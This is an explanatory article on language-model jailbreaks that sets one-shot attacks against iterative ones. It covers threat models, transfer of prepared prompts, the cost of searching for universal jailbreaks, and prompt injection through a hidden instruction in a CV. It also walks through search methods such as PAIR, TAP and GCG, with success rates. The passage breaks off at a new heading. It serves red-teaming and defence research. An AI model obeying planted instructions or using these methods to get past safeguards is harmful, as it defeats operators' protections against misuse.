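# One-shot and iterative jailbreak attacks: how the two modes are defined, what each costs, and how they relate to attacker access

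## Jailbreaks, queries and what an attacker can observe

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a language model give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers have sorted jailbreaks by the trick in the wording, by the weakness they exploit and by how much of the model's inner workings the attacker can see. Jailbreaks can also be sorted by how the attacker queries the model. In a one-shot attack, the attacker sends a single query for each thing they want, without earlier answers from that model to guide them. In an iterative attack, the attacker sends many queries and uses earlier answers to choose later queries. The distinction matters to anyone who tests or defends a model, because a thousand queries cost more and leave more traces than one, but also give the attacker more to learn from.

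### Refusal, and what counts as getting past it

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using very large collections gathered largely from the internet, and the model picks up some abilities that its developers would rather not offer to the public. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues describe the usual remedy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks and terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers train the model further on good answers written by people, then collect people's judgments of which answers are better and reward the model for producing the preferred kind. One result is that the model refuses requests for help with something dangerous. The harmful abilities may still be there, and an attacker aims to recover them. Many operators also filter what goes into the model and what comes out. An outsider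 can't easily tell the model from its filters, so "target model" here covers both.

NIST classifies a jailbreak as a kind of direct prompting attack, which is an attack by the system's own user. If a third party plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will read, NIST calls it indirect prompt injection.

Zhou, Sun and Meng, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, a survey of 43 jailbreak methods, write the process down formally:

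- *x* is a harmful request that the target would normally reject.
- The attacker applies a transformation *f* to it, which gives a new prompt *x′* = *f*(*x*).
- The target produces an answer *y*, drawn from the probability distribution *P*(· | *x′*) over possible answers to that prompt.
- A judge compares *y* with a safety objective *G* and returns true if the answer violates it, false if not.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so each answer is a sample from a distribution. The same prompt may be refused once and answered in full the next time. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model, and its verdict is yes or no even when the answer is only partly useful.

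This definition covers only the final prompt and the model's answer. It omits the search for *f*, which is where one-shot and iterative attacks differ. The formula is the same whether the attacker worked out the transformation in advance on a different model or found it after forty refusals from this one.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give almost the same definition but use the judge differently. Their judge compares the answer with the original request and returns true only if the answer fulfils the request's intent. They deliberately withhold the rewritten prompt from the judge, since the rewriting may have changed the wording so much that an answer could fit the new prompt but miss the original request. The difference matters because an answer can break a developer's rules and still be useless to the person who asked, and a judge that checks only for rule-breaking would count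 it as a success.

Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of requests for which the attack succeeds. If a tester runs an attack on 50 harmful requests and the judge returns true for 20 of them, the ASR is 40%. ASR is the most common measure in the literature, but it is limited. Xu and colleagues object that an attack with a high ASR may fail to reproduce from one run to the next, and that two attacks with similar ASRs may exploit different weaknesses and so need different defences. An ASR is also hard to interpret unless the tester states how many tries each request got.

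### What the attacker can see, and how the attacker may act

Security researchers begin an analysis with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without a threat model, a claim that a system is secure has no definite meaning, because a system that is secure against one kind of attacker may still be vulnerable to another.

NIST's vocabulary includes terms for the goals and capabilities of attackers on generative AI. Attackers may want to disrupt a service, corrupt its output, extract private information or enable misuse, and jailbreaks belong mainly under misuse. They may be able to control training data, the model itself or outside documents that the model reads. The most important capability for jailbreaks is *query access*, the ability to send a deployed model inputs and receive its outputs. Services differ in how much query access they give. Some let users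 adjust the randomness of the answers, and some return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to possible next words or word fragments.

For knowledge, Vassilev and colleagues use three levels. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has little or none beyond what the ordinary interface provides, and gray-box covers the range between, whose borders different authors draw differently. Their white-box attacker knows even the training data. Work on jailbreaks usually means something narrower. Xu and colleagues, for instance, give their white-box attacker the model's parameters, gradients and architecture but do not assume access to the training data. (Gradients are the quantities that show how a small change in the input would change the output.)

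All of this concerns *access*, or what the attacker can see. *Interaction*, or how often and in what order the attacker may act, is a separate matter. The threat model in *SoK* combines the two in passing when it describes a black-box attacker as someone who can use only the model's interface, observe the responses and "iteratively adapt prompts". A black-box attacker may instead send one prompt and stop. Even someone with a full copy of the target's weights may spend a week of computation on that copy and then send the deployed system only one message.

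The same paper's comparison of attacks has one column for access and another for whether the attack needs feedback from the target. Of the 34 attacks it lists, 28 are black-box, and ten of those need no feedback. Black-box attacks therefore differ in how they interact with the target. Zhou and colleagues also treat interaction as a separate dimension, classifying attacks as one-shot, iterative or parallel. Their "model accessibility" dimension records whether an attack relies on open or closed models, which is not quite the same as whether it is white-box. NIST's glossary has no entry for one-shot or iterative attacks.

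### Requests, calls, turns, conversations and accounts

Papers often report a number of "queries" or "attempts" without defining the unit, and different units can give quite different counts even in ordinary use. Suppose a public library runs a chatbot with instructions to talk only about books, and Ana wants a soup recipe and a limerick from it. She asks for the recipe, gets a refusal, rephrases her message in the same conversation and gets the recipe. She then opens a new conversation and asks for the limerick. The chatbot refuses. She presses "try again" twice, and the chatbot refuses the same message both times. Finally, she logs in under her brother's account, asks once more and gets the limerick.

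| Unit | Meaning | Ana's total |
|---|---|---|
| Request | One thing the user wants answered or done | 2 |
| Target call, or query | One answer generated by the target, refusals included | 6 |
| Turn | One message and its reply, inside a conversation whose earlier messages the target can see | 4 |
| Conversation | A series of turns that share one history | 3 |
| Account | The identity under which the service records use | 2 |

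The two extra presses of the button add target calls but no turns, because Ana sent no new message. Her success rate is 100% per request but one in three per call. Which unit matters also depends on who or what is being considered. The target can use earlier messages only within the same conversation, unless the service gives it a memory. An operator that limits or bans users typically does so by account, and someone who pays for each answer cares about calls.

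No count records whether Ana's later messages depended on the earlier replies. She may have rephrased in response to the wording of the refusal, or she may have had both versions ready from the start. Cryptographers were drawing that distinction by the 1980s.

### Precursors in cryptography and image classification

A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce for a given message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. In *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988) classified forgers by how they choose the messages they see signed before attempting a forgery. In a *generic* chosen-message attack, the forger chooses the whole list of messages without reference to the victim's public key. In a *directed* attack, the forger chooses the list after seeing the public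 key but before seeing any signatures. In an *adaptive* attack, the forger chooses each message based on the signatures already received, and so uses the signer as an oracle, the cryptographic term for a source that answers any query put to it. They considered the adaptive attack quite natural, and gave the example of a notary public who has to sign more or less any document on demand.

In this classification, a directed attack gives the forger knowledge of the target, which a generic attack lacks, and an adaptive attack adds feedback. The classification therefore already separated access from interaction. These distinctions also mattered in practice, because a proof of security against one kind of attack need not extend to the next. Goldwasser and colleagues cite an earlier scheme that was proven secure against generic attacks, assuming that large numbers are hard to factor, but nobody knew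 how much a directed or adaptive attack might help a forger.

*Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (Bleichenbacher, 1998) showed that an attacker can decrypt an intercepted message with only one bit of feedback per query, from a server that reveals whether the text it has just decrypted has the right format. The attacker multiplies the hidden message by a chosen number, which RSA allows without decrypting anything, and submits the result. If the server accepts the format, the product must lie in a known range, which narrows down the message. Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack needs about 2²⁰ queries, or roughly a million, for a 1024-bit key. Nearly all of them go on the first few acceptances, because a blindly chosen number passes only about once in 360,000 tries. After that, the attacker can choose numbers that are more likely to pass,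 and each further halving of the possible range takes about eleven queries.

A "non-adaptive" attack in cryptography is not the same as a one-shot attack. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes non-adaptive from adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks by whether the attacker's decryption queries must stop before the ciphertext to be broken arrives. Until then, even a non-adaptive attacker may make many queries and let each depend on the last. The timing of queries matters as well as their number. Phan and Pointcheval (2004) defined levels of security by how many queries the attacker may make before and after receiving that ciphertext, and found that no number of later queries can make up for the loss of an earlier one, or the reverse.

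Machine learning researchers studied similar questions through adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. The early methods needed white-box access. For attackers without it, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack by what the classifier returns. In a *score-based* attack, attackers see the classifier's confidence in its labels. They can estimate the gradient, which they can't compute directly, from how those scores change as they alter the image. In a *decision-based* attack, they see only the final label. An early decision-based method took a random walk along the boundary where the label changes, and later ones needed fewer queries. Both kinds of attack are iterative, but each answer reveals more in a score-based attack. Recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries.

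The other route was *transfer*, which exploits the fact that an adversarial example made for one classifier often fools another that does the same task, even if the two have different designs or training data. An attacker can therefore work on a stand-in and send the target only the finished example. This works much more often when the attacker will accept any wrong label than when the attacker wants a particular one. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reports on an attack that built its examples on a group of openly trained models and made no preparatory queries to the target, the commercial image classifier Clarifai. Only 18% of the examples designed to produce one particular wrong label transferred.

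Some transfer attacks query the target before the final attempt. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attacker starts without a substitute model and trains one on the labels the target returns for artificial inputs. (NIST's taxonomy describes these queries as score-based, although the paper's attacker uses only labels.) A follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), reports misclassification rates of 96.19% against a commercial classifier from Amazon and 88.94% against one from Google after 800 such queries. Delivering the adversarial example may take a single query, but its success depends on the earlier 800 answers, so the attack is not one-shot by the definitions used here, even if its last step looks brief to the operator.

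## One-shot attacks: a single query with no feedback

Zhou and colleagues define one-shot attacks as those in which each malicious prompt gets one attempt, and the attacker can't use the target's answer to improve it. The attacker therefore has to do any work on the prompt before sending it.

A one-shot attack, as defined here, gets one chance per request. "One chance per prompt" would be slightly too loose, because it would include someone who writes a hundred different prompts for the same request and sends each once.

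The survey labels 16 of its 43 methods one-shot, and two of those 16 iterative as well. Some of the labels suggest that the mode depends on how someone runs a method, not on the method itself. AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, is listed once as iterative and again as one-shot for the version that transfers finished prompts to another model. AdvPrompter, a model trained to write attack prompts, has one entry for success on the first try and another, marked iterative, for success within ten tries. The survey's text gives AmpleGCG, also a trained prompt-writer, as an example of one-shot preparation, but the table labels it parallel.

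*Static* and *dynamic* are related terms. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the safety organisation FAR.AI, defines an attack as dynamic if it repeatedly changes its prompts based on the target's responses or internals. Rewriting a prompt with an attacker model that never sees the target's answer is static, and so is sending a follow-up message whose wording was fixed in advance. A static attack can therefore involve several target calls and several turns without using any feedback, so results for static attacks are not necessarily results for one-shot attacks.

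### Preparing the prompt elsewhere

Zhou and colleagues describe three ways to prepare a one-shot prompt: optimising it on a surrogate model, writing a template meant to work on many models, and training a generator.

A surrogate is a model that the attacker controls and uses as a stand-in for the target. The attacker tries a prompt on it, scores the answer, keeps the variants that score best and repeats. If the attacker has the surrogate's weights, they can also use gradients to guide the search. The attacker can do all of this on their own hardware, where the target's operator can't see it, but must assume that the target has roughly the same weaknesses as the surrogate. There is some reason to expect this, since developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, and Zhou and colleagues trace shared weaknesses to that similarity. However, a long search can also fit the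 prompt to quirks that only the surrogate has.

The surrogate usually also lacks the target's filters, which can matter a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a jailbreak, found by automated search, that completed 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with blocking switched off. The model scored 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the added text reduced its ability by almost nothing. With the safeguards running, the same jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and after further fixes it succeeded on none. An attacker who rehearsed on an unfiltered surrogate could see a success rate near 83% and not know that the target's safeguards would stop most or all of the attempts. Some of those safeguards read the model's internal activations, and OpenAI trains them separately for each model, so it is hard to practise against them on a different model.

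A universal template is a frame of text into which the attacker can insert any request. Writing one is mostly human work, because the author has to know how several models behave and which weaknesses they share. The author needs no knowledge of the particular target, much as Goldwasser and colleagues' generic forger draws up its list of messages without looking at the victim's public key, but does assume that the weakness is widespread and will last. Once a fixed template is public, it is easy to recognise, and developers can train a model to refuse it or build a filter for it. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) found that well-known templates built on a fictional persona worked on at most 1% of requests against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, a lower rate than for requests sent without a template.

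The attacker builds a generator by training a language model on jailbreaks that have already worked. The generator then turns each new request into an attack prompt in a single pass, with no search. Collecting the examples and training on them takes most of the effort, and each further prompt takes very little. The method depends on what worked in the examples also working on the target, and the examples become outdated as developers change their models. If attackers use someone else's commercial model to write their prompts, that model may refuse to write them after a safety update. An openly available model on the attacker's own machine won't change in this way.

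### How well prepared prompts transfer

Early results suggested that attacks transfer easily between models. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known gradient-based attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), as transferring well to ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. GCG uses gradients to optimise a string of text that the attacker appends to the request. The paper also reports that one gradient-based method reached an attack success rate (ASR) of no more than 35% against Llama-2-chat, an open model with stronger safety training.

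In a newer comparison, Luo and Han took prompts that white-box methods had produced and sent them to each of six models as a black-box attacker would. The figures below are the percentages of 100 harmful requests for which at least one of up to 15 calls to the target model succeeded.

| Prompts | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 83 | 7 | 22 | 56 | 7 | 5 |
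| GCG | 100 | 42 | 40 | 99 | 15 | 2 |
| AmpleGCG, a generator | 98 | 19 | 26 | 98 | 16 | 5 |
| Random search guided by log-probabilities | 100 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 9 | 44 |

GCG prompts succeed almost every time on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. They do only modestly better than asking outright on GPT-4o and slightly worse on Claude Sonnet 4, although the latter gap, three requests in a hundred, could easily be chance. The generator, a model trained to write the prompts, shows almost the same pattern, so it did not solve the transfer problem.

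The last row is harder to explain by newer models being more resistant, because those prompts worked on 44% of requests against Claude Sonnet 4 and on 2% against the much older Llama 2. A one-shot attacker cannot know beforehand which of these cases the target will be.

All of these figures overstate the success rate of a true one-shot attack, because each request got up to 15 tries. If GCG succeeded on 15 of 100 requests against GPT-4o, each of those 15 requests had between 1 and 15 successful tries. If all 15 tries were used on every request, the average success rate per try would therefore be between 1% and 15%.

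### What a single query gains and gives up

Zhou and colleagues credit one-shot attacks with several practical advantages. A single query fits within almost any rate limit, and a service that looks for repeated attempts will see only one (a later section discusses whether this makes the attack harder to detect overall). A prompt that wasn't written for a specific target can also be tried on others with no further work.

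Zhou and colleagues inferred these advantages from the design of the methods and ran no experiments to compare the modes. Reusability is partly a requirement, because a prompt that nobody can adjust to the target will fail unless it depends on something that many targets share. The transfer results show how often such prompts fail. Zhou and colleagues also list success rate among the advantages, because a single query can evade detectors of repeated attempts, but they then say that the lack of feedback may lower success compared with iterative attacks. Both effects are possible, and which one is larger depends on what the operator monitors.

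Having no feedback can reduce the number of requests an attacker gets answered. Suppose prompt A works on 40 of 100 requests and prompt B works on a different 40. An attacker with one query per request gets 40 answers with either prompt. An attacker who can switch to the other prompt after a refusal gets 80. The prompts are the same in both cases, so the 40 extra answers come entirely from learning where the first prompt failed.

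Recent tests suggest that this disadvantage is large on well-defended models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covered 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. Disguising a request's wording in a fixed way had almost stopped working, and adaptive iterative attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes.

### Spreading the cost of a search

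A one-shot attack can look cheap because somebody has already paid for it. Suppose that finding a working prompt costs *C*, that attackers then use it *n* times, and that each use costs *c* for the single query. The average cost per use is

*C*/*n* + *c*.

As *n* grows, the cost of the search fades and only the price of a query remains. Accountants call this amortisation.

A prompt found by search can be reused in a one-shot attack only if it works on requests other than the one it was found for. OpenAI's system card calls a jailbreak *universal* if it works across many prohibited requests without a redesign for each. Timm and colleagues require a universal jailbreak to succeed on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats). They collected 67 building blocks from papers, code repositories and online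 communities, added a few of their own, and tested 1,000 random combinations. For Grok 4.5, 63 of the combinations were universal, at an average search cost of about $58 each. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 were universal, at an average of about $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

With those two search costs, and an assumed price of two cents per query, the average cost per use comes to:

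| Number of uses | Search costs $58 | Search costs $278 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $58.02 | $278.02 |
| 100 | $0.60 | $2.80 |
| 10,000 | $0.026 | $0.048 |

An iterative attack that starts afresh for every request and makes 20 calls each time would cost 40 cents per request at the same price, excluding the cost of an attacker model. The $58 prompt becomes cheaper after 153 uses and the $278 prompt after 732. If the reused prompt works 75% of the time and the iterative attack 90%, the two should be compared by cost per success, and the $58 prompt needs 186 uses to become cheaper.

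The search itself was not one-shot. No single combination changed in response to the target, but Timm and colleagues could only learn which combinations were universal by running them on the target and reading the answers. A person who later copies one of the winners and sends it once has had no feedback of their own. That person's attack is one-shot, although the prompt carries the results of somebody else's queries. The label depends on whose queries one counts. (The same attacker may also reuse a prompt and revise it between requests, which is a kind of learning that a later section takes up.)

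The copier pays only *c* and needs little skill, which is one reason to worry about the publication of jailbreaks. Anthropic has a separate heading for highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks in a risk report.

Publishing a prompt also shortens the time it works. Timm and colleagues adapted public techniques instead of copying them word for word because they expected providers to have patched the exact prompts in wide circulation. A patch limits *n*, so if it arrives after 50 uses, the $58 prompt will have cost $1.18 per use. The idea behind the prompt may still work in a new wording, which would give the next search a better starting point than the first.

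### Expert hours behind a reusable jailbreak

For well-defended systems, the cost *C* is mostly skilled time. The best evidence on it comes from red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. The newest official account, from July 2026, covers GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, several rounds of access to the system. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity misuse, often within hours, and some kept working throughout long tasks such as developing exploits.

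Those testers could read the exact policy wording, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' labels as they worked. An ordinary attacker lacks this information and would presumably need longer. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

Timm and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family, within days of the system card and found no universal combination, even among the 500 that experts chose by hand. Of those 500, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The GPT-5.6 result is compatible with AISI's because the leaderboard used prepared combinations of mostly public techniques, while AISI's experts could study each result and build something new. A defence can therefore be strong against ready-made prompts and still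 fail after a few hours of informed work.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading systems released six months apart. Both were vulnerable to universal jailbreaks for biological misuse, which took an expert ten minutes to find on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. The difference in method matters as much as the ratio. On the earlier system, the expert found and applied a publicly known weakness, so someone else had already done most of the work counted in *C*. On the later one, the expert had to develop a new attack. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

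Progress was also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reported that a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Their developers also can't patch the copies people already have, so nothing limits *n*. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into defence. General capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness between models.

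The time needed for a jailbreak rose from minutes to hours between 2024 and 2025, at least for the best-defended systems and for biological misuse. The 2026 figure for GPT-5.6 is still in hours, but it concerns cybersecurity and testers with unusual access, so it should not be read as a continuation of that trend. Studies also define success differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports tests of a defence developed at Anthropic in which a single strategy had to get detailed answers to eight set questions. An answer counted if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards, and participants reported their own development time. Measuring only the time to the first useful answer would give a much smaller number.

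Searching for jailbreaks can also take machine time. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours in its automated search for universal jailbreaks. Few attackers could match this defender's computing resources, but the example shows that human hours alone can understate the work a search requires.

### Instructions planted in documents

Sending only one query is usually the attacker's choice, but in indirect prompt injection the attacker may have no alternative. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in a CV, hoping that an employer's screening model will read it and recommend an interview. The applicant submits the file once and never sees the model's reply. If the model ignores the instruction, the applicant doesn't find out why and can't rephrase it.

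The applicant also knows less than an ordinary one-shot attacker, who types a prompt into a chatbot, controls the whole message and usually knows which model will read it. The applicant doesn't know the employer's instructions to the model or what else is in the conversation, and may not know which company made the model. The hidden text therefore has to work across all the situations in which a model might read it. If situation *k* occurs with probability *w*ₖ and the text works there with probability *p*ₖ, its chance of success is the sum of *w*ₖ*p*ₖ over all situations. Suppose half of employers use a model that follows the hidden instruction 60% of the time, and the other half use one that follows it 2% of the time. The applicant's chance with an employer picked at random is 31%. Even if the first model always followed the instruction, that chance would rise only to 51%.

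A planted instruction isn't always a jailbreak in the sense used here. Safety training doesn't teach a model to refuse a request like "Recommend this candidate", and the harm comes from whose instruction the model follows. Luo and Han test only direct attacks, so their transfer figures may not apply to planted text. The two problems overlap when the planted text asks for something the model should refuse from anyone.

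An attacker who never sees the model's response may still find other sources of feedback. An applicant who can find out which model the employer uses could open an account with the same provider, feed the CV to that model and revise it until it works. The employer would still see a single document, but the attack would no longer be one-shot. The effects of the attack can also provide feedback. An interview invitation is weak evidence that the instruction worked, and an agent that can browse the web may give a clearer sign by loading a page on a server that the attacker controls. From one such visit, the attacker learns only that the instruction worked, but an attacker who can edit the document and wait for the next reader can use the presence or absence of visits to improve the text. Developers have reason to prepare for this. Anthropic, for example, tests its agents' resistance to prompt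 injection against adaptive attackers, including through a live bug bounty.

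## Iterative attacks: each query chosen from earlier answers

A job applicant who watches for page visits and then rewrites the hidden text is carrying out an iterative attack, because the new wording depends on how the old one did. In general, an attack is iterative if query *n* + 1 is a function of the target's answers to queries 1 to *n*. If *x* is the harmful request, *x′* a prompt and *y* an answer, then

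*x′*ₙ₊₁ = *g*(*x*; *x′*₁, *y*₁, …, *x′*ₙ, *y*ₙ).

The function *g* can be a person's judgement, a program or another language model, and it may involve chance. A one-shot attacker has no earlier answer *y* to use as input to *g*.

An attack is iterative if a different answer to an earlier query could have led the attacker to write a different next prompt. Someone who works down a fixed list until a prompt succeeds uses the answers only to decide whether to send another query. Their tenth prompt would have been the same whatever the first nine refusals looked like. Such attacks belong with repeated tries, which the next section covers.

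Zhou and colleagues label 25 of their 43 methods iterative, some in combination with another mode. They also define the iterative mode by feedback, but they assign the label by whether the attacker queries the target once, in sequence or simultaneously. Queries can come in sequence without depending on each other, so a method could be labeled iterative without fitting the definition. Zhou and colleagues also describe iterative attacks as "multi-turn", although many of these attacks open a new conversation for every query.

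### The loop

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that most successful prompting attacks share one optimisation loop, whether gradients, reinforcement learning, a search algorithm or a person drives it. With the stopping rule included, the loop has five parts:

1. *Propose.* The attacker writes a candidate prompt or has an attacker model write it. This takes computation or effort on the attacker's side.
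2. *Query.* The target answers the prompt. The attacker pays for a target call, and the operator gets a record of it.
3. *Judge.* The judge decides whether the answer is a success, and may also score how close it came. This usually costs another model call.
4. *Revise.* The attacker decides what to keep and what to change. An attacker model that rereads the whole history has more to read, and so costs more, in each round.
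5. *Stop.* The search ends when the judge reports a success or the budget runs out. Without a budget, the attacker could spend any amount on a request that never works.

The quality of the proposals affects how many target calls the attacker needs. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) ran the same search against the open model Vicuna with three attacker models. Mixtral succeeded on 88% of requests and took 10.0 queries per success. Vicuna, attacking itself, succeeded on 78% and took 20.0. GPT-3.5, the largest of the three by the paper's figures, did worst, at 69% and 28.6 queries. The researchers suggest that its safety training interfered and that getting it to reply in the required format was harder.

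A false positive from the judge stops the search and leaves the attacker with a useless answer, while a false negative makes the attacker discard a prompt that worked and send more queries. Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 prompts and answers. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, 88% of the time, but marked 16% of the failures as successes. They chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, because it marked only 7% of the failures as successes, although it also missed 47% of the real successes. Their reported success rates are therefore probably too low, and some of their searches probably continued after finding a prompt that worked.

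Even a 7% error rate could be serious in a long search. If each of 90 failed answers had an independent 7% chance of passing, the judge would wrongly record a success on more than 99% of requests. That did not happen, since the same judge recorded no successes against Claude 2. The errors presumably come from answers that are harder to classify than plain refusals. A search can still produce many such answers, because it favours whatever the judge scores highly. Nasr and colleagues found that automated judges could be exploited in this way, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

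The published search strategies differ mainly in how they propose and revise prompts. The figures below come from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced most of the models tested. The figures are useful for comparing the methods, but they do not show how well the methods work on current systems.

### Refinement along one line

Chao and colleagues tested a method called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). An attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and the judge returns 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for a failure. After a failure, the attacker model uses the prompt, answer and score to assess what to improve, then writes a new prompt. It has access to the whole search history, but the target receives only the current prompt, so each query is a separate one-turn conversation.

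The search continues only after a score of 0, so the score shows only that the last prompt failed. Any guidance for the attacker model on how to change the prompt has to come from the text of the answer.

Chao and colleagues ran up to 30 separate lines of refinement per request, each with at most three queries, for a maximum of 90 queries to the target. Successful searches took an average of 10.0 queries against Vicuna, 23.7 against GPT-4 and 56.0 against Llama 2. The success rates on those models were 88%, 48% and 4%.

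It isn't clear how much of this success came from the refinement. When Chao and colleagues let the lines run to twelve queries, successes were most likely on the first or second query. A success on the first query uses no feedback from that line, and a success on the second uses one answer, so some of PAIR's successes came from prompts that would have worked in a one-shot attack. In lines of more than 50 queries, the attacker model got stuck in a loop and performance fell. Zhou and colleagues label PAIR both iterative and parallel.

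### Tree search with pruning

*Tree of Attacks*, by Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, extends PAIR into a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of each current prompt. A second model, the evaluator, removes variations that have drifted from the original request. The target then answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search. Otherwise, the ten highest-scoring prompts go into the next round, for up to ten rounds. PAIR is the special case with one variation per round and no pruning.

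Unlike PAIR's yes-or-no verdict, the ten-point score can rank failed prompts, so the search can continue from the more promising ones. If the evaluator removed no prompts before they reached the target, a full search would take 4 queries in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the remaining eight, for a total of 340. The reported averages are far lower. The table gives Mehrotra and colleagues' results on 50 harmful requests.

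| Target | PAIR: success | PAIR: mean queries | TAP: success | TAP: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 94% | 14.7 | 98% | 11.8 |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |

TAP succeeded more often than PAIR on both GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, using 60% fewer queries on GPT-4o but about twice as many on Claude 3 Opus. TAP's average of 16.2 queries on GPT-4o is less than the 20 that two unpruned rounds would take, so most of its searches there probably ended early, as PAIR's did. These averages seem to include failed searches, since PAIR has an average of 60.0 queries on Llama 2 with no successes. Chao and colleagues averaged over successes only, so the query counts in the two papers are not directly comparable.

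Mehrotra and colleagues also tested TAP with parts removed, using GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, success fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the search up to 40 times per request to make up for its smaller size. Without the check for prompts that drift off topic, success fell to 72% and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. The check affects success as well as the number of queries because only ten prompts are kept each round, and off-topic prompts can take the place of on-topic ones.

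TAP's saving is in calls to the target. It also calls the evaluator on every variation, including those never sent to the target, and the query counts exclude these calls. A more serious concern is that GPT-4 both guided the search as evaluator and judged the results in the table, so the search could have favored answers that GPT-4 wrongly scores as jailbreaks. Mehrotra and colleagues also graded the answers by hand, without knowing which method had produced them, and got qualitatively similar results. They reported a 13% false positive rate for the automated judge.

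### Evolving a pool of prompts

Evolutionary search keeps a pool of prompts instead of a single chain or a tree of revisions. *GPTFUZZER* (2023) starts with human-written jailbreak templates. It repeatedly selects a template, has a language model alter it, and tests the result on the target. The judge's verdicts affect which templates stay in the pool and which ones the search picks again.

A search that always picks the best template so far may exhaust one idea and miss others, while one that picks at random wastes queries on templates that have never worked. *GPTFUZZER* balances the two approaches. It also found that some templates that failed on the target succeeded after alteration, so a failed template may still be worth keeping. The method changes only the template, not the harmful question inside it, so a successful template can be reused with other questions, but a filter could catch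 the prompt by looking for keywords in the question.

Random search can be seen as an evolutionary algorithm with a population of one. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) attached a string to the request and changed a few neighbouring word fragments in it at a time. They kept a change only if it made the target model more likely to begin its response by complying, and allowed up to 10,000 rounds per search. That is far more than PAIR or TAP used, partly because random search chooses changes without using a model to analyse what might have caused a refusal.

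### Gradient-guided search on open weights

Like random search, GCG changes a string attached to the request, but it uses the model's gradients to choose which changes to try. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) define a loss to minimise,

*L*(*x′*) = −log *p*(*t* | *x′*),

where *t* is an opening phrase that agrees to the request and *p* is the probability that the model begins its answer with it. The idea is that a model that has begun to comply will usually continue. At each step, the gradient gives a rough estimate of which replacements, at each position in the string, would lower the loss most. The attacker picks a random batch from these candidates, computes the exact loss for each and keeps the best one.

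GCG usually runs for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, or 256,000 evaluations in total. With it, Zou and colleagues got harmful behaviour from Vicuna for 99 of 100 requests. Chao and colleagues measured a 56% success rate on a larger version of Vicuna, using different requests and Llama Guard as the judge. The measured success rate of a single method can therefore depend a great deal on the test, even on closely related models.

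The 256,000 evaluations aren't target calls in the sense used here. The attacker runs them on a copy of the model, and each one produces a number instead of a written answer. They are also much quicker. Chao and colleagues timed GCG at about 1.8 hours per request and PAIR at 34 seconds, which is a ratio of about 190 to 1. The ratio of their queries on Vicuna is more than 25,000 to 1. (A later section compares methods under equal budgets.)

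GCG is iterative against the model whose gradients guide the search, and one-shot against any other model that receives only the finished string.

### Feedback from text and feedback from internals

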